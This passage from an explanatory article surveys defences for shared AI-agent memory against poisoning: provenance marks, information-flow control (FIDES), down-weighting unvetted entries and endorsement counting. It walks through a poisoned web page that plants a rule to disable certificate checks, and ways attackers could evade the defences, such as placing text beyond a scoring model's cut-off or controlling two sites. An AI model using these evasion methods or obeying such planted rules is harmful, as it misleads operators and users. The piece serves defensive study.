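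$$\mathrm{trust}(c)=\max_{p\in P_c}\;\mathbf 1[\,w(p,c)>\tau\,]\cdot\mathrm{trust}(p),$$

where $P_c$ is the set of possible parents, *w* is the estimated influence of a parent (between 0 and 1), and τ is a threshold. Suppose the attacker's page has an influence of 0.8 on the rule, the company manual has an influence of 0.5, and the threshold is 0.3. Both parents count. The page has label 3 and the manual has label 0, so the rule gets label 3. Ouyang and Hou prove that a mark persists through any number of summaries and sessions as long as the influence at every step exceeds the threshold.

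The MemLineage paper compares its design with a store that checks only signatures, using three scripted attacks. The signatures stopped one attack, in which an unregistered writer added entries, but failed against another in which the agent summarised the attacker's text and signed the summary as its own work. MemLineage stopped all three. Because a script set the course of each attack and the strength of each influence, these results confirm the logic of the design but don't measure how well it would trace influence in a real model.

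A further test ran six banking attacks against an agent that used a live model. Only one succeeded with no defence, so the researchers deliberately made the agent vulnerable. All six attacks then succeeded without parent tracking, and none succeeded with it.

### How marks get lost

How well marking works depends on the estimate of each text's influence on a lesson. The simplest method gives full weight to every text in the context. This preserves every mark as long as the list of parents is complete, but it also marks lessons that had nothing to do with the page. An agent that browses all day would soon produce only marked lessons.

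Searching for copied passages would be more selective, but it would miss too much. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) cites work on how unsafe influence can survive rewording and reuse in memory even when no exact text remains. MemLineage can instead use a second language model to score each parent's influence. In one scripted test, this score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting. With a threshold of 0.3, the mark would survive the fourth rewriting, at a score of 0.31, and disappear at the fifth, at 0.22. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a system that allows five rewritings needs a threshold of 0.1 or lower, which also marks more innocent lessons.

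A lost mark is particularly dangerous because MemLineage labels an entry as trusted if none of its parents scores above the threshold. An attacker could therefore write a page designed to make the scoring model give it a low influence score. Ouyang and Hou pass the page to that model as quoted data and tell it to ignore any instructions inside. They also cut each text to about 2,000 characters. This leaves less room for manipulative text, but if the cut keeps the beginning of a page, as is usual, an attacker could put the false rule further down, in the part the scoring model doesn't receive. An operator can instead make "untrusted" the default, but this causes more false alarms.

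Another approach avoids guessing by identifying the inputs that seem to matter and then having the model produce its answer again from those inputs alone. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier research that did this and got answers of comparable quality. If an agent can still write the lesson after the runtime has removed the page from its context, the lesson doesn't need the page's mark. However, each lesson needs extra calls to the model.

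### Integrity levels

The idea behind these marks dates to Kenneth Biba's report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which assigns integrity levels to programs and data. Under its strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. An agent that contributes to a trusted lesson store could then never open a public web page. A milder policy, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. An agent could then open the attacker's page, but for the rest of the task it could write only to a less trusted part of the store.

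Information-flow control applies such rules to every piece of data as it moves through a system. Siu and colleagues trace the method to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work and argue that memory poisoning is the kind of violation the method was designed to catch.

At Microsoft, Costa and colleagues built a version for AI agents, called FIDES. Each piece of data has a label, and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If an ordinary agent followed this rule, a single untrusted email would stop it from taking any consequential action for the rest of the task, because the email stays in its context. To keep such text out of the context, the FIDES runtime stores the email under a variable name and gives the planning model only that name. The model can forward the email by passing the name to a tool, without reading the text. If the model needs a summary, it calls a second model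 that has no access to tools, and the runtime stores the summary under another name.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and attacks hidden in the data that agents read. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, 21 succeeded when FIDES hid untrusted text but didn't enforce its rules, and none succeeded when it enforced them. These counts follow a manual review of the benchmark's verdicts. The result depends on correct labels. No attack in the test arrived with a trusted label, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark targeted it, which an operator can't do without knowing where the next attack will come from.

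The protection has a high cost. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Type of task | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average falls from 84% to 42% when the basic agent must follow the rules, and FIDES recovers only 8 points of that. Many of the failures are intended. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the rules block the payment because an attacker could have written the file. Other failures happen because the model gets confused about variable names. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with rules grew from 8 points to 16. Both models are old, and current ones would probably lose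 fewer tasks to confusion, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the rules forbid.

FIDES protects less well against deception than against hijacking. An attacker can still manipulate the summary that the second model writes. FIDES can also restrict the second model to a yes-or-no answer, and Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may let such an answer influence consequential actions, because a single bit cannot carry an injected instruction. But if the agent asks whether the payment service requires certificate checks to be off, a false "yes" is enough for the certificate page's attack to succeed.

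A fleet would need to enforce the labels while an agent is planning and also preserve them after the task ends. Ouyang and Hou point out that FIDES does the first but doesn't preserve the labels when the model writes a derived lesson to memory.

### Giving unvetted entries less weight

A store can accept a marked lesson and limit its influence instead of rejecting it. Singh's memory gives a statement the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its wording, so a perfectly worded page from a source scored 0.2 still gets 0.2. In a test that flooded the memory with repeated false statements, the attack never succeeded against this rule and always succeeded against simpler memories. Singh notes that the rule also needs marks that stay with a claim when a trusted intermediary repeats it, which the tested system did not implement. Without them, a claim that an agent copied from the page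 would get the agent's own higher score.

In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of weighting entries by origin. Membrane is a guard that decides whether a language model should answer a request. Its memory holds safety examples rather than general lessons, and each example pairs the conditions for blocking a harmful request with those for allowing a similar harmless one. The researchers tested its resistance to poison only on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests to which they had added harmless counterparts.

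In the first set of tests, the attacker could influence the guard only through its normal learning process. At a 20% poison rate, the success rate of an attack meant to make the guard accept harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. A separate attack meant to make the guard refuse harmless requests raised wrong refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. Poisoned examples appeared in at most 7.5% of retrievals, and a filter then removed 33% to 40% of those examples. Poison in an ordinary lesson store may reach its readers far more often, as it did in Ahn and Chang's experiments.

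In the second set of tests, a stronger attacker wrote examples straight into the store. Wrong refusals rose to 32.1%, although the guard still accepted at most 2.5% of harmful requests. Choi and colleagues then gave entries that had not gone through the learning process a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. These entries were no longer retrieved, and wrong refusals returned to 10.8%.

The weight almost amounts to a ban on unvetted entries. Membrane ranks entries by their similarity to the request, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the weight. A text whose vector is at right angles to the request's still has a similarity of 0.5, but an unvetted entry scores at most 0.1 after weighting. It therefore ranks below practically every vetted entry, including irrelevant ones. A true and useful lesson with this weight would also go unseen until the store ran short of vetted entries.

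A deceived agent resembles the first attacker because its lesson reaches the store by the normal route, so reducing the weight of direct writes wouldn't affect the certificate rule. The fleet would have to reduce the weight of lessons derived from unvetted pages, whoever wrote them, and it needs a provenance record to do that.

### Forty reports from one page

Suppose 40 agents submit the certificate rule in nearly the same words. A simple vote would count 40 reports. But the runtime's log traces all of them to the attacker's page, so the server counts them as one report and holds the rule back until a second, independent source supports it. This works even for agents that took the rule from another agent's lesson, because the log traces those reports to the page too.

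Real records would be less tidy, because each agent probably had a dozen texts in its context and the runtime can't be sure which one the rule came from. A cautious server could check whether any single outside source appears in all 40 records, because that source alone could be responsible for every report. If 39 agents read the attacker's page and the fortieth read only the payment company's documentation, no single source accounts for all 40 reports, and the rule has the support of two sources.

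The server also needs to recognise when agents have read the same page, so each record should include the page's address and, where possible, its owner. A fingerprint of the text isn't enough, because many pages show each visitor a different date or advertisement, and 40 visits could produce 40 fingerprints. The record should also include a copy of the text, so that a reviewer can see what the agents read even if the attacker has since restored the page.

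The second source can be a test instead of another page. For example, an agent could try to connect to the payment service with certificate checks on. If the connection works, the rule is false, and somebody who only controls a web page can't fake that result. Connecting with the checks off wouldn't show whether the rule is true, since that also worked for the agents that believed the page.

Current systems don't necessarily count this way. The records in *SuperLocalMemory* identify the writers, so the certificate rule would appear to have 40 separate origins. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory that makes an entry available to everyone once enough users or agents have endorsed it, with at most one endorsement per identity. Its experiment with live agents required ten endorsements. If the 40 agents all read the same page, they could give the rule four times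 the endorsements it needed, unless one of them objected and sent it to a review panel.

Jiang and colleagues require a separate decision for each endorsement, and the reviewer sees the source. This helps only if reviewers make different mistakes. In their simulations, when reviewers made similar errors, the store was more likely to accept poisoned entries and to reject sound ones. They recommend drawing reviewers from diverse models and users, but each run of their live experiment used a single model family to explore tasks, check what it had learned and review the shared entries. None of the 12 malicious entries they submitted received general approval.

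The log lists pages but not who controls them, so an attacker who controls two websites can meet a two-source requirement unless the second source must be hard to take over.

Provenance records are more clearly useful after somebody discovers the poison. The server can then remove only the false lessons and everything derived from them, instead of excluding the deceived agents and losing their sound lessons too. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends version histories, expiry dates and rollback for agent memory, as in databases. But a rollback is only as precise as the record. If the runtime listed every text in the context as a parent, the server would also discard sound lessons that an agent wrote while the poisoned page was in its context.

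### Useful lessons from untrusted places

Agents learn most of their useful lessons from outside material, such as documentation, error messages, forum posts and tool output. Treating everything derived from this material as untrusted makes a fleet safer but, according to the same paper, could prevent much of an agent's useful work. Singh's cap would similarly hold back a true correction that appeared only on a forum.

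Siu and colleagues answer that tracking can help without being perfect. Operators can choose how precisely to track each kind of risk, and they can flag a suspicious action without blocking it. Flagging alone is reasonable for a lesson about formatting dates, but for the certificate rule it does little good unless somebody reads the flag before the next agent connects.

A defender can also let people or models approve exceptions. In PerMIT, the agent sees only a placeholder for untrusted memory, and a separate model without tools searches that memory. If the agent needs the content, a confirmation gate displays the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or a language model decides whether to release it. Jiang and colleagues prove that every argument passed to a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or an exact value that somebody approved for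 that tool.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on attacks that plant a dormant instruction in memory and later try to steal data. When the agent's own model acted as the reviewer, no attack succeeded with any of four models. The score for useful work was 1 to 7 points out of 100 lower than with a reviewer who always decides correctly. That is a much smaller loss than in the FIDES test, although the tasks and measures differ. A reviewer may find it easier to notice an unexpected recipient for private data than a false statement about a payment service. Jiang and colleagues say that "trusted" in their system refers to origin and authorisation, not factual correctness. A reviewer who believes the certificate page will therefore approve the rule, and the proof will still hold.

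Frequent requests for approval can also cause what Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue, in which users approve without much thought. Sharing approvals could reduce the burden. In a simulated community of 120 users, reusing other people's endorsements cut the number of approvals each user had to give by 38%. Useful knowledge can also get through the gate. On telephone-support tasks new to the agents, shared lessons raised the average completion score by about 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11 for Kimi K2.5. The gain for GLM-5, which already scored about 96 without them, was too small to distinguish from chance.

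With MemLineage, a defender can reject part of a lesson and keep the rest. The operator can list which kinds of source may determine each setting of a sensitive tool. An outside page could then supply the address format for the payment service, while only the user or the company's security policy could switch off certificate checks. If the agent proposes a value from the wrong kind of source, the gate can replace it with one from an authorised source and try again. Somebody has to write these rules for each tool and realise beforehand that certificate checks need one.
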